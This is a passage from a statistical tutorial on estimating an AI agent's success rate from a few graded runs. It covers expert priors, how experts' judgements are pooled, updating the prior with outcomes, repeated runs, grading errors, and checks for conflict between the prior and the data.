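If the evaluator cares about only one type of task, asking the experts for a range on the total is simpler. In the example, the experts are 95% sure that the success rate on long, ambiguous tasks with search tools lies between 38% and 80%. This range matches the 95% interval of Beta(12, 8), so the prior's strength no longer depends on assuming independence.

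### Writing the prior as extra data

A single Beta distribution is enough while all the runs are on the same type of task. If the evaluator later adds short tasks or tasks without search tools, the prior has to cover the regression coefficients as well. The conditional means prior of Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson does this by combining the experts' Beta(a, b) judgements for several types of task, called design points. *Synthetic Priors* shows how to fit the resulting model. The analyst adds each judgement to the data set as a + b imaginary runs on that type of task, with a successes, and fits an ordinary logistic regression to the real and imaginary runs together.

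The posterior for the coefficients β is then

posterior(β) ∝ ∏ⱼ μⱼ^aⱼ (1−μⱼ)^bⱼ × ∏ᵢ pᵢ^yᵢ (1−pᵢ)^(1−yᵢ)

The first product runs over the design points, where μⱼ is the success rate that the coefficients imply for type j. The second runs over the real outcomes, where pᵢ is the success rate for the task in run i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Standard regression software finds the peak of this distribution. *Synthetic Priors* also gives an algorithm that samples from the whole distribution and needs no tuning.

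In the example, the analyst could use the type of task in the test and three variants that each lack one of its features. The numbers of pseudo-outcomes don't have to be whole numbers.

| Type of task | Expected success rate | Pseudo-successes | Pseudo-failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, ambiguous, with tools | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| Short, ambiguous, with tools | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Long, clear, with tools | 73% | 7.3 | 2.7 |
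| Long, ambiguous, without tools | 43% | 4.3 | 5.7 |

With four types and four coefficients, the prior for each type's success rate is exactly the Beta distribution in its row. If all the real runs are long, ambiguous tasks with tools, the other three rows therefore have no effect on the estimate for that type. They matter once the evaluator runs other kinds of task.

The construction treats the four judgements as independent, which isn't very realistic here. An expert who is wrong about how the agent handles ambiguity will be wrong about three of the four types in the same direction. The table of pseudo-outcomes ignores this, so the coefficient for length has a standard deviation of about 1.0, when the experts gave 0.25. According to Hosack, Bedrick and colleagues offer guidelines for choosing design points where independence is credible. Hosack's own method elicits the dependence instead.

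The choice of design points also determines where the prior has most influence. *Synthetic Priors* illustrates this with the 23 space shuttle launches before the loss of Challenger, seven of which had at least one failed O-ring, a rubber seal in the booster rockets. The prior on the probability of failure is Beta(8, 2) at 31°F, the temperature on the day of the disaster, and Beta(1, 9) at 81°F. Together these equal 20 pseudo-launches, so the prior carries nearly as much weight as the real launches. At 31°F, the estimated probability of failure is 87%, with an interval from 62% to 99%, compared with 99% and an interval from 89% to 100% under a flat prior. The prior has an even larger effect at 65°F, where the estimate is 36% instead of 57%. The engineers' imagined judgements concern only the two extremes, but a logistic curve that passes near both can take only a limited range of values between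 them.

The imaginary runs keep their full weight even if the experts are wrong. *Synthetic Priors* contrasts this with prediction-powered inference, which uses a small labelled sample to correct errors in a large set of machine predictions. Pseudo-outcomes have no such built-in correction, so the paper recommends repeating the analysis with different numbers of them, starting from zero, to see whether the conclusions change.

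### Combining several experts

The first table gave one set of answers for the whole panel, but each expert has her own distribution. The usual way to combine them is the linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' probability densities. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a description of software for clinical trials, gives its mean and variance:

mean = Σ wₖmₖ

variance = Σ wₖ(sₖ² + mₖ²) − mean²

Here mₖ and sₖ are the mean and standard deviation of expert k's distribution, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. In Penn's example, one clinician expects 30% of patients to respond, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and another expects 42%, with a standard deviation of 10. With equal weights, the pool has a mean of 36% and a standard deviation of 10.9 points, which is larger than either clinician's own because it includes the disagreement between them.

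A linear pool may have several peaks, which makes it awkward to use in a regression. Moment matching replaces it with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance. For coefficients, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) writes the variance as the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their best estimates, which again preserves their disagreement.

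The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' densities, each raised to the power of its weight. If every weight is 1, the experts' precisions (1 divided by the variance) add up. Suppose each of five experts holds the prior Beta(12, 8). Averaging the five identical distributions leaves Beta(12, 8), which is equivalent to 20 outcomes. Multiplying them on the log-odds scale adds up the pseudo-outcomes and gives Beta(60, 40), which is equivalent to 100. The 95% interval shrinks from 38%–80% to 50%–69%.

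Whether 100 is the right number depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. If each expert had watched 20 different runs of similar agents, the panel would have seen 100 runs, and adding them up would be correct. But if all five had read the same report on 20 runs, the panel would know no more than one of its members. Zou and Liu prove that the unit-weight pool is the exact posterior if the experts' errors are independent and the analyst starts from a flat prior. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a similar condition for forecasts of events, that the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome. It advises much smaller weights because evidence usually overlaps a great deal, and cites a finding that weights of 2/m for m experts, which add up to 2, work well on real forecasts. Weights of that size would make the five experts' prior worth 40 outcomes.

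Multiplication is dangerous when the experts share an error. Suppose that all five experts have only seen agents handle tasks with tidier instructions than those in the test, and that the agent's true success rate is 40%. Beta(12, 8) gives rates of 40% or below a probability of 3.5%, while Beta(60, 40) gives them a probability of about 0.003%. Recruiting more experts with the same background would make this worse. Zou and Liu show that if all the errors contain the same bias, the pooled estimate converges on the wrong value while its variance keeps shrinking in proportion to the number of experts. The probability that its interval contains the true value then tends to zero.

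Most panels probably fall between complete independence and complete overlap. If each pair of experts has errors with correlation ρ, the average of n experts has the same variance as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five experts are equivalent to 1.7, and their prior is worth about 33 outcomes instead of 100. Adding more experts can never bring the total above 1/ρ, which is two experts or 40 outcomes here. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for a large group of equally good experts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, apply the formula to ten language-model judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 and find them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

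An analyst seldom knows ρ for a human panel, because estimating it requires many past judgements with known answers. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) summarises work by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, who model dependence separately from each expert's reliability. Shared training, methods or data can make experts redundant even if each is good. The analyst can at least ask the experts what their estimates are based on, and count only once any source that several of them used.

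Multiplying also hides disagreement. In the malware pilot described earlier, the five final estimates for the hardest task were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%. Suppose each expert's distribution had been a Beta worth 20 outcomes. The linear pool would have a mean of 58% and a standard deviation of 19 points, and a Beta with those moments would be worth only about five outcomes. The unit-weight product would have the same mean but be worth 100 outcomes, and its 95% interval, 48% to 68%, would contain none of the five estimates. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) warns of this effect, and adds that one expert who gives some value a probability of zero rules it out for the whole group. The paper uses linear pooling instead. Even the linear pool is a poor summary of groups this divided, and Penn recommends reporting such disagreement separately.

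Multiplying the experts' priors doesn't inflate the result if the weights add up to 1. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) shows that the result is then another Beta distribution, whose parameters are the weighted averages of the experts' own. Five copies of Beta(12, 8), for example, give Beta(12, 8) again. Confident experts still count for more. In the paper's example, four experts expect a component to survive with probabilities of 95%, 80%, 90% and 70%, and their priors are worth about 19, 4, 9 and 3 outcomes. With equal weights, the pooled mean is 90%, while the plain average of the four opinions is 84%.

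*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that with a linear pool, updating each expert's prior and then averaging gives a different answer from averaging first and then updating. The answers differ because updating the average shifts weight towards the experts who predicted the data best. The order makes no difference with a logarithmic pool whose weights add up to 1. An evaluator who uses a linear pool should therefore combine the experts' priors before the test and keep the result as the prior, so that nobody can choose the order after seeing the results.

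For a test of ten runs, averaging with equal weights is the safer default. Averaging wastes some of the experts' knowledge if they have independent evidence, but the alternative can let one mistake they all share outweigh the whole test.

### Asking the experts whether they accept the prior

Before the test, the analyst can show the experts what their prior implies about its results. The prior predictive distribution gives the probability of each possible number of successes. For k successes in ten runs under Beta(12, 8), the probability is

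C(10, k) × B(12 + k, 18 − k) / B(12, 8)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed, and B is the Beta function, which appears in the scaling of every Beta distribution. The full list is short enough to read out:

| Successes in ten runs | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 17.3% |
| 6 | 20.4% |
| 7 | 19.1% |
| 8 | 13.6% |
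| 9 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1.8% |

The analyst can then ask the experts whether they agree that two or fewer successes would happen only about once in 30 such tests, and whether a perfect score is really less likely than three successes. Hosack also recommends showing experts what their answers imply, in graphs and numbers, so that they can correct their answers during the session.

Suppose one expert objects that agents of this kind sometimes fail to operate the search tools at all, so two or fewer successes should have a probability of at least 7%. The analyst could keep the prior's mean but reduce its weight to that of seven outcomes, which gives a probability of about 7%. But it may be better to ask how often such a breakdown happens and include it in the prior as a separate possibility. If the experts think the whole list is too optimistic, they should reconsider their estimates for the baseline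 and the factors.

Asking about ten runs is a rather imprecise way to check the prior's strength. Priors worth 7, 20 and 100 outcomes, all with a mean of 60%, give standard deviations of 2.3, 1.9 and 1.6 successes in ten runs, and few experts could say which of these fits their beliefs. The standard deviations differ more for 100 runs, at about 18, 12 and 7 successes, so the analyst should also ask about an imaginary test of that length, even though nobody plans to carry it out.

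The analyst should also show the experts the success rates that the coefficients imply for other types of task, such as 88% on short, clear tasks with search tools. The experts may accept 60% on the test but reject the 88%, which would mean that the coefficients contain errors that cancel out on the test.

All of this has to happen before anyone sees a graded run, because experts who know the result can easily persuade themselves that they expected it. Testing the prior against the real outcomes is a separate step that comes later. In the example, the experts accept the list, and the evaluator records Beta(12, 8), the date and the experts' reasons before the first run.

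## Updating the prior with a few graded outcomes

After recording the Beta(12, 8) prior, the evaluator runs the agent once on each of the ten tasks, and two runs succeed. Adding two successes and eight failures to the experts' pseudo-outcomes gives a posterior of Beta(14, 16), with a mean of 47%.

| | Mean success rate | 95% interval | Probability that the agent fails more often than it succeeds |
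|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prior, before the test | 60% | 38% to 80% | 18% |
| Expert prior, after the test | 47% | 29% to 64% | 64% |
| Uniform prior, after the test | 25% | 6% to 52% | 97% |

The 47% is a weighted average of the experts' 60% and the observed 20%. The experts get two-thirds of the weight because their prior counts as 20 outcomes and the test supplied ten. The 22-point gap between this estimate and the one from the uniform prior comes entirely from the experts' opinions, so the evaluator should report both estimates.

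Further runs would narrow the gap slowly. If the agent kept succeeding on 20% of tasks, the expert prior would give an estimate of 33% after 40 runs and 27% after 100, while the uniform prior would give 21% at both points.

The posterior is the same whether the evaluator updates after every run or once at the end, so she can decide after each run whether to continue. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on Bayesian evaluation of language models, recommends collecting samples until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance. An expert prior lets her stop sooner under this rule. After ten runs, the interval is 35 points wide with the expert prior, while reaching that width from a uniform prior would take about 20 runs at the same success rate. Stopping ten runs earlier is justified only if the experts were roughly right. The update doesn't test their prior, even though they had given two or fewer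 successes a probability of only about 3%, so checking for such a conflict is a separate step.

### Which estimate was wrong

To predict the agent's success on other types of task, the evaluator also has to update the baseline and the three coefficients. A normal approximation makes this possible by hand. Two successes in ten correspond to log-odds of −1.39, and the variance of this measurement is about 1/(10 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.625. The experts' estimate for the same quantity, the sum of the baseline and the coefficients, was 0.40 with a variance of 0.2275. The sum then moves towards the measurement by the fraction

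0.2275 / (0.2275 + 0.625) = 0.27

of the distance between them. The distance is 1.79, so the sum falls by about 0.48, to −0.08, which is a success rate of 48%. The approximation is rough with so few successes. Fitting the logistic regression exactly gives a fall of 0.58 and a success rate of 46%.

If the errors in the experts' estimates are independent, each estimate takes a share of the fall equal to its share of the prior variance:

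| | Before the test | Share of the fall | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1.30 | 27% | +1.17 |
| Length | −1.00 | 27% | −1.13 |
| Ambiguity | −0.60 | 18% | −0.68 |
| Search tools | +0.70 | 27% | +0.57 |

The ambiguity coefficient changes least because the experts were surest about it. The test provided no evidence that they had judged ambiguity better than length. If they had given search tools a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.25, its coefficient would have accounted for 60% of the fall after the same ten runs.

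The updated table can therefore look more informative than it is. The standard deviation of the sum drops from 0.48 to 0.41, but the standard deviation of the length coefficient drops only from 0.25 to 0.24. The predicted success rate on baseline tasks also falls, from 79% to 76%, although the agent never attempted one. This prediction is an inference from the experts' stated uncertainty, and the evaluator shouldn't present it as a test result.

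To find out whether the experts misjudged length, the evaluator would have to compare long tasks with short ones that are equally ambiguous and come with the same tools. Estimating all four numbers takes at least four types of task. One good mix has some tasks that are only long, some that are only ambiguous, some that only have search tools, and some with all three features. Each factor is then present in half the tasks and independent of the others, so every run helps to estimate every coefficient. For the same number of runs, each coefficient has roughly half the variance it would have if the evaluator used the tasks in the test and three variants that each lack one feature. The mix works only if the factors don't strengthen or weaken one another, because the evaluator can't separate such interactions from the effects of single factors with only four types of task.

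Ten runs are too few to measure the length coefficient well, however the evaluator divides them. Five long and five short tasks would give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 1.4, whereas the experts claim to know the coefficient to within 0.25. Matching their claimed precision would take about 330 runs. An evaluator with ten runs should normally use them all on the type of task she has to report on.

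### How close the experts have to be

Whether the expert prior improves the estimate depends on how far its mean is from the truth. Let p be the true success rate, n the number of outcomes, m the prior mean and k the prior effective sample size. Averaged over possible test results, the squared error of the posterior mean is

[k²(m − p)² + n × p(1−p)] / (n + k)²

The first term comes from the experts' mistake and the second from luck in the test. Without a prior, the observed success rate has an expected squared error of p(1−p)/n. The first expression is smaller than the second when

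|m − p| < √[ p(1−p) × (1/n + 2/k) ]

For ten outcomes, a prior worth 20 outcomes and p(1−p) = 0.24, the limit is 0.22, so the experts can be wrong by up to 22 percentage points before their prior makes the estimate worse. For a prior worth two outcomes, the limit is 0.51, so a weak prior is unlikely to make the estimate worse, though it can't improve it much either. As the prior gets stronger, the limit approaches 0.15, the standard error of the observed rate.

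Applied to Beta(12, 8) and a test of ten runs, the formula gives these typical errors (the square root of the expected squared error), in percentage points:

| True success rate | Observed rate alone | Uniform prior | Expert prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 12 | 27 |
| 30% | 14 | 13 | 21 |
| 40% | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| 50% | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| 60% | 15 | 13 | 5 |
| 70% | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| 80% | 13 | 12 | 14 |

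Compared with using the observed rate alone, the expert prior cuts the typical error to a third if the experts are exactly right, but doubles it if the true rate is 20%. The uniform prior has a slightly smaller typical error than the observed rate at every success rate in the table, and the expert prior improves on the uniform prior only when the true rate is between about 42% and 77%.

The same formula shows how strong a prior should be. For a given error in the prior mean, the expected squared error is smallest when

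k = p(1−p) / (m − p)²

The best strength for the prior depends only on the experts' accuracy, not on the number of runs. With p(1−p) = 0.24, the prior should carry the weight of 24 outcomes if the experts miss by 10 points, six if they miss by 20, and fewer than three if they miss by 30. Beta(12, 8) is about right for experts who typically miss by 11 points. The evaluator can't know the miss in advance, but she can estimate a typical one from the same experts' past predictions, if she has any.

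### A trial on benchmark results

Ergun and colleagues tested prior strength on real AI results, although their prior came from public benchmark records, not from experts. They built the prior for the competition mentioned earlier, which is part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. AIMS, a Stanford research lab, organises the competition and sets out the rules in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*. Each team submits a program that predicts whether an AI system will answer a given benchmark item correctly. The program receives descriptions of the system and the item but can't run the system. The hidden test uses benchmarks absent from the public training data.

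For each pair of system and benchmark, the organisers split the items at random into two halves. They reveal outcomes from one half to the program and score its predictions on the other half, once each after revealing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 outcomes. They use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a program that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. The final figure averages the six scores, with half weight for the first and last, so it depends mostly on accuracy when the program has seen very few outcomes.

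On 79 public pairs, Ergun and colleagues kept their fitted prior means and varied how many outcomes the prior was worth:

| Prior effective sample size | Average Brier score | Brier score after 31 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2082 | 0.1744 |
| 1 | 0.2024 | 0.1743 |
| 2 | 0.2003 | 0.1742 |
| 8 | 0.2094 | 0.1759 |
| 32 | 0.2288 | 0.1919 |

A prior worth two outcomes did best, and the formula for the best strength explains why. The expected Brier score of a prediction q is p(1−p) + (q − p)², where the first term is luck that no forecaster can remove. The prior worth two outcomes scored 0.2531 before any outcomes and 0.1742 after 31. These scores imply that p(1−p) averaged about 0.169 over the pairs and that the squared error of the prior means averaged about 0.084. The prior means were typically off by 29 points, and the best strength was 0.169/0.084, or about two. The same averages imply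 that the prior worth 32 outcomes would score 0.192 after 31 outcomes, which matches the table.

A prior mean of 0.5 for every pair did no worse than the fitted means. Even with no outcomes, the fitted means scored 0.2531, slightly worse than the 0.25 of a constant 0.5. Clearly wrong means made the average score worse at first. With a strength of two, it rose to 0.2420 when the prior mean was 0.1 for every pair and to 0.2320 when it was 0.9. After 31 outcomes, however, all the means tested gave scores between 0.1742 and 0.1751.

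A panel of experts might not do as badly, but these results show how accurate it would have to be. When p(1−p) is 0.169, a prior worth 20 outcomes is the best choice only if its mean is typically about 9 percentage points from the truth, which is a third of the error Ergun and colleagues got using millions of past responses.

The team also reports a score of 0.1885 from a single run on the competition's hidden data. Its paper doesn't include the detailed scoring log. According to AIMS, the platform draws a new sample of hidden data for each submission during development, so the score depends partly on which pairs it drew. The organisers had planned to announce winners in September 2026 (*The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open*, 2026), but they now accept code until 20 November (*The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*). Ergun and colleagues wrote before that deadline, so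 they had no final ranking to compare their score with.

Outside information can be more useful if it is specific to the system under test. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, predict a model's benchmark score from the scores of other models that gave similar answers to similar questions. They tested the method on 93 models and 18 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. With one graded answer per task, the observed score was off by 29 points on average and their method by 14. With eight answers, the observed score was off by 9 points, their method by 11, and an ensemble of methods by 7. The outside information therefore still helped after it had become less accurate than the observed score.

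Borrowing information did not always help. Helm and colleagues also tried item response theory, which estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model. On the HELM tasks, its estimates were off by about 34 points with either one or eight answers, a much larger error than that of the observed score.

### Repeated runs on the same task

The simple Beta update is right for ten different tasks run once each. If the evaluator instead had only two suitable tasks and ran the agent five times on each, each later run on a task would count as less than a full outcome.

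If the evaluator runs each task r times, n runs in total are worth

n / [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

independent outcomes. The denominator is called the design effect, and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same task. In the terms of Milletarì and Kundu, ρ is the variance of the success rate between tasks divided by μ(1−μ), where μ is the average success rate. The formula has the same form as the one for experts with correlated errors. Here is what it gives for ten runs:

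| How the evaluator spends ten runs | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks, once each | 10 | 10 |
| Five tasks, twice each | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Two tasks, five times each | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| One task, ten times | 1.8 | 1.1 |

With two tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the two successes and eight failures count as 0.67 successes and 2.67 failures. The posterior is then approximately Beta(12.67, 10.67), with a mean of 54%. Ignoring the clustering would give a mean of 47%, which is too far from the experts' estimate.

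High correlations are common for agents. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, analysed four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents, with about ten runs per task. On most tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A simple binomial model can't reproduce this pattern because it assumes the same success rate for all tasks of the same difficulty, or a rate that varies only moderately. The researchers instead used a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from

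Beta(pφ, (1−p)φ)

Here p is the average success rate and φ controls how much tasks differ. The correlation between two runs on a task is 1/(1 + φ), so it is 0.5 when φ = 1 and 0.9 when φ = 1/9. When φ is small, most tasks have success rates near 0 or 1. For the GAIA results, the beta-binomial model scored better than the binomial model on a measure of how well each would predict new data.

The evaluator can put the expert prior on p and use such a model to estimate how much the repeated runs count. But ten runs provide very little information about φ, so φ needs a prior too. Luettgau and colleagues use a prior for φ with a mean of 10, a value that corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09, although their model has a separate term for differences between tasks. That prior did little harm with 11,650 observations, but with ten runs it could largely determine the result. It would be better to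 estimate φ from similar benchmarks on which agents have made repeated attempts.

### Borrowing from related results

*HiBayES* is a hierarchical model that estimates the success rates for several groups of tasks together, assuming that they come from a common distribution. The fewer results a group has, the further its estimate moves from its own data towards the overall average. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

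Suppose the agent in the example has also attempted a very large number of other tasks and succeeded on 60% of them, and its log-odds of success vary between types of task with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other tasks then give a prior with a mean log-odds of 0.41 and a variance of 0.25. This is nearly identical to the experts' prior, and by the same normal approximation it moves the estimate from 20% to about 47%. Unlike the experts' prior, it comes from the agent's own record. Its weakness is that it assumes long, ambiguous tasks with search tools belong to the same family as the others.

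Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. This advice applies to small groups within a larger set of results, as in their GAIA analysis. With ten outcomes and no related data, there is nothing to pool, and the estimate depends on the prior for the overall average. For that prior, they use mildly informative distributions, such as a normal distribution on the log-odds scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This puts 95% of its weight on success rates from 12% to 88% and carries about as much information as four outcomes. They also suggest basing the prior on past experience with models from the same family or developer, and using the posterior from one evaluation as the prior for the next. An expert prior could also serve as the prior for the overall average.

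*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three other methods as the amount of data changes. One of these is the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful in a small test, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because any prior steadies an estimate by pulling it towards the same value each time, even if that value is wrong.

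### Partial credit

Graders may also give partial credit. *Don't Pass@k* extends the Beta update to this case with a Dirichlet prior, which assigns pseudo-outcomes to each possible grade. Suppose the experts' 20 pseudo-outcomes consist of 12 full successes, four half successes and four failures, and the ten runs produce two full successes, three half successes and five failures. Adding the counts gives 14, 7 and 9. The estimated rate of full success is still 14/30, or 47%, while the estimated average score is (14 + 3.5)/30, or 58%. The evaluator has to decide which to report, and the experts have to say how often they expect half successes.

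Partial credit can make a small test more informative about the average score. The scores in these ten runs vary less than pass-or-fail results with the same average would, so they give as much information about that average as roughly 15 pass-or-fail results. They still count as only ten outcomes for estimating the rate of full success.

Steps within an attempt, though, are even more strongly correlated than runs on the same task, so each completed step shouldn't count as a separate outcome. Ten attempts at the AI Security Institute's 32-step cyberattack don't amount to 320 outcomes, because a model that gets stuck at one step may never reach the rest.

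For longer scales, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use ordered logistic regression. Each response has a position φ on a hidden scale (not the φ of the beta-binomial model), and cutpoints divide that scale into grades:

log-odds of a grade of j or lower = cⱼ − φ

A coefficient that raises φ by 0.5 raises the log-odds of exceeding any grade by 0.5. If the top grade means success, the experts' coefficients for success can therefore go into this model unchanged. This assumes that length, for example, makes a half success harder to the same degree as a full one. A scale from 1 to 10 has nine cutpoints, too many to estimate from ten runs, so a small test should use a scale with few grades or a prior for the cutpoints.

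### Grading errors

Suppose a grader passes 90% of true successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures. If the true success rate is p, the share of runs that pass is

0.1 + 0.8p

A change in p now has a smaller effect on the results, so each grade is less informative. At a true success rate of 40%, ten such grades give about as much information as 6.3 correct ones, and at 20%, about as much as 5.3. At 10%, half of all passes are mistakes, and ten grades give only about as much information as 3.9 correct ones.

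In the example, one or both of the two passes may be false, which suggests a lower success rate. But the evidence is also weaker, which keeps the estimate closer to the experts' 60%. The second effect is larger here, so the posterior mean rises from 47% to 49%.

This calculation requires known error rates, which evaluators often don't have, especially when a language model does the grading. According to the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, these autograders tend to favour outputs from their own model family and can also favour longer answers or a particular style. More runs with the same grader don't average out these systematic biases.

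The model of Dubois and colleagues, also at the institute, treats the grader as another factor in the regression. With two graders and two language models, the position of a response on the hidden scale is

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

where the grader variable is +1 for the autograder and −1 for a human, and the model variable is coded in the same way. The difference between the graders is 2β₁. The regression estimates it together with the difference between the language models, so the researcher doesn't need a separate study of the grader. Extra terms can show whether an autograder favours its own model family, or whether graders disagree more on some questions than others. If there are several graders, a hierarchical version treats each one's leniency as a draw from a distribution for humans or for autograders, which helps when some have graded only a few responses.

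In one of the paper's examples, humans and autograders score the same responses, and a standard measure of agreement comes out below zero, low enough to make the autograders look useless. The regression attributes most of the disagreement to a constant difference in strictness, and agreement rises substantially once the researcher removes that difference. The source of disagreement matters because an evaluator can correct for a strict grader much more easily than for an erratic one. All the examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect, but not how large these biases are in practice.

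If one autograder has graded all ten runs, the regression can't distinguish a strict grader from a weak agent, just as it couldn't separate length from ambiguity when all ten runs were of one type. The evaluator needs a prior for the grader's bias or human grades for some of the same runs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against computing statistics directly from an autograder's raw scores, which it describes as common practice in AI evaluation. The paper's software can instead correct the scores with prediction-powered inference, which uses a small labelled sample to correct machine predictions. With only ten runs, a person can check every grade. If that isn't practical, the evaluator should choose the runs to check at random, because checking only the surprising ones would bias the estimate of the grader's errors.

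## Checking whether the outcomes contradict the prior

Bayes' rule combines the experts' prior with the test results no matter how far apart they are. In the example, it combined an expected success rate of 60% and an observed rate of 20% into an estimate of 47%, which neither source supports very well. Before relying on such an estimate, the evaluator should check whether the results would have been surprising if the prior were right.

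Statisticians call such a disagreement prior-data conflict. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish it from a failure of the model. The model in the example treats the ten runs as independent and equally likely to succeed. It fails if the results are surprising at every possible success rate. In a prior-data conflict, some success rates fit the results well, but the prior gives those rates very little weight.

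The evaluator can check the model against the order of the results but not against the count, because two successes in ten fit a success rate of 20% perfectly. If the agent succeeded in the first two runs and then failed eight times in a row, the evaluator should suspect that something changed during the test. Given two successes in ten independent runs with a constant success rate, this order has a probability of 1 in 45, whatever that rate is and whatever the experts believed. Evans and Moshonov advise checking the model before the prior, because a conflict with the prior means little if the model is wrong. Collecting more runs won't correct a wrong model, although it will eventually outweigh a bad prior.

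Some Bayesians see no need for the check, since a prior that honestly records someone's beliefs still does so after a surprising result. Evans and Moshonov reply that people who use the analysis will still want to know about the conflict. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to check an elicited prior, which is that a conflict points to a problem in the elicitation, even if there are enough data to make the prior's influence negligible.

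### How improbable the result was

George Box proposed the basic check in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He divided a Bayesian model into a predictive part, for criticising the model, and a posterior part, for estimating its unknowns. The analyst calculates the probability of the observed data under the prior predictive distribution, then adds up the probabilities of all possible data sets that were no more probable. A small total means the data were surprising under the model. In *Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982), Box argued that Bayes' rule completely solves the problem of estimation, but that criticising a model requires this kind of reasoning about data that might have occurred.

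Box's check gives odd answers when applied literally to the sequence of ten grades. There are 120 sequences with three successes but only one with none, so the prior assigns any particular sequence with three successes a lower probability than ten straight failures. If all ten runs had failed, the check would give 0.59, which suggests no conflict, whereas it gives 0.20 for the actual result.

Evans and Moshonov apply the check only to the minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the unknown quantity. For ten independent runs, this is the number of successes. They prove that the distribution of the rest of the data, such as the order of the results, doesn't depend on the prior, so the rest can't be used to detect a conflict with the prior.

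The experts approved a list of the probabilities of each number of successes before the test. The check needs only four of its eleven entries, shown here with more decimal places:

| Successes | Probability under Beta(12, 8) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00097 |
| 1 | 0.00685 |
| 2 | 0.02506 |
| 10 | 0.01761 |

The first three rows add up to a lower-tail probability of 0.033, which is the probability of a result at or below the observed one. Evans and Moshonov instead count every result that was no more probable than the observed one. This adds the result of ten successes, which was less probable than two, and raises the total to 0.0505.

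A common convention treats any probability below 0.05 as a conflict, and it is the default in Penn's software. By that convention, the lower-tail probability (0.033) shows a conflict and Evans and Moshonov's total (0.0505) narrowly doesn't. An evaluator worried only that the experts were too optimistic has reason to use the lower tail, while one equally concerned about a surprisingly good result should use the total. She should choose before the test so that she can't pick the verdict she prefers. She should also report the probability itself, since 0.033 and 0.0505 are nearly the same amount of evidence.

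Approximations can make a larger difference. Penn's software represents both the prior and the data by normal distributions. Its formula gives 0.016 for this example, partly because it calculates the sampling error at the observed rate of 20%, where success counts vary less than at the experts' 60%. The software also reports four other measures of conflict, but Penn notes that all five depend on the same distance between the prior mean and the data. Agreement among them therefore doesn't amount to five separate pieces of evidence. He adds that such checks usually lack the statistical power to justify simply accepting or rejecting the prior.

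Evans and Moshonov point out that the rule for stopping the test also affects the check, although it does not affect the posterior. Suppose the evaluator had planned to run the agent until it succeeded twice, and the second success came on the tenth run. The check would then use the probability of needing ten or more runs, which is 0.013. An evaluator who decides after each run whether to continue therefore has to record the stopping rule to interpret the check.

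Evans and Moshonov's method can also give different answers for a continuous measurement depending on how the analyst expresses the summary, as Chakraborty, Nott and Evans (2022) explain in *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference*. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, avoid this by measuring how far the posterior has moved from the prior and comparing that with the movement expected under the prior. In the example, zero, one and ten successes would all have moved the posterior further than two did, so this check also gives 0.0505.

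Whichever version she uses, the evaluator also needs to know how much the conflict affects the estimate. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the estimates from the expert prior and from a uniform prior. In the example, the two differ by more than 20 points, so the conflict matters even if the probability from the check narrowly misses the threshold for flagging it.

### Comparing the experts with a vague prior

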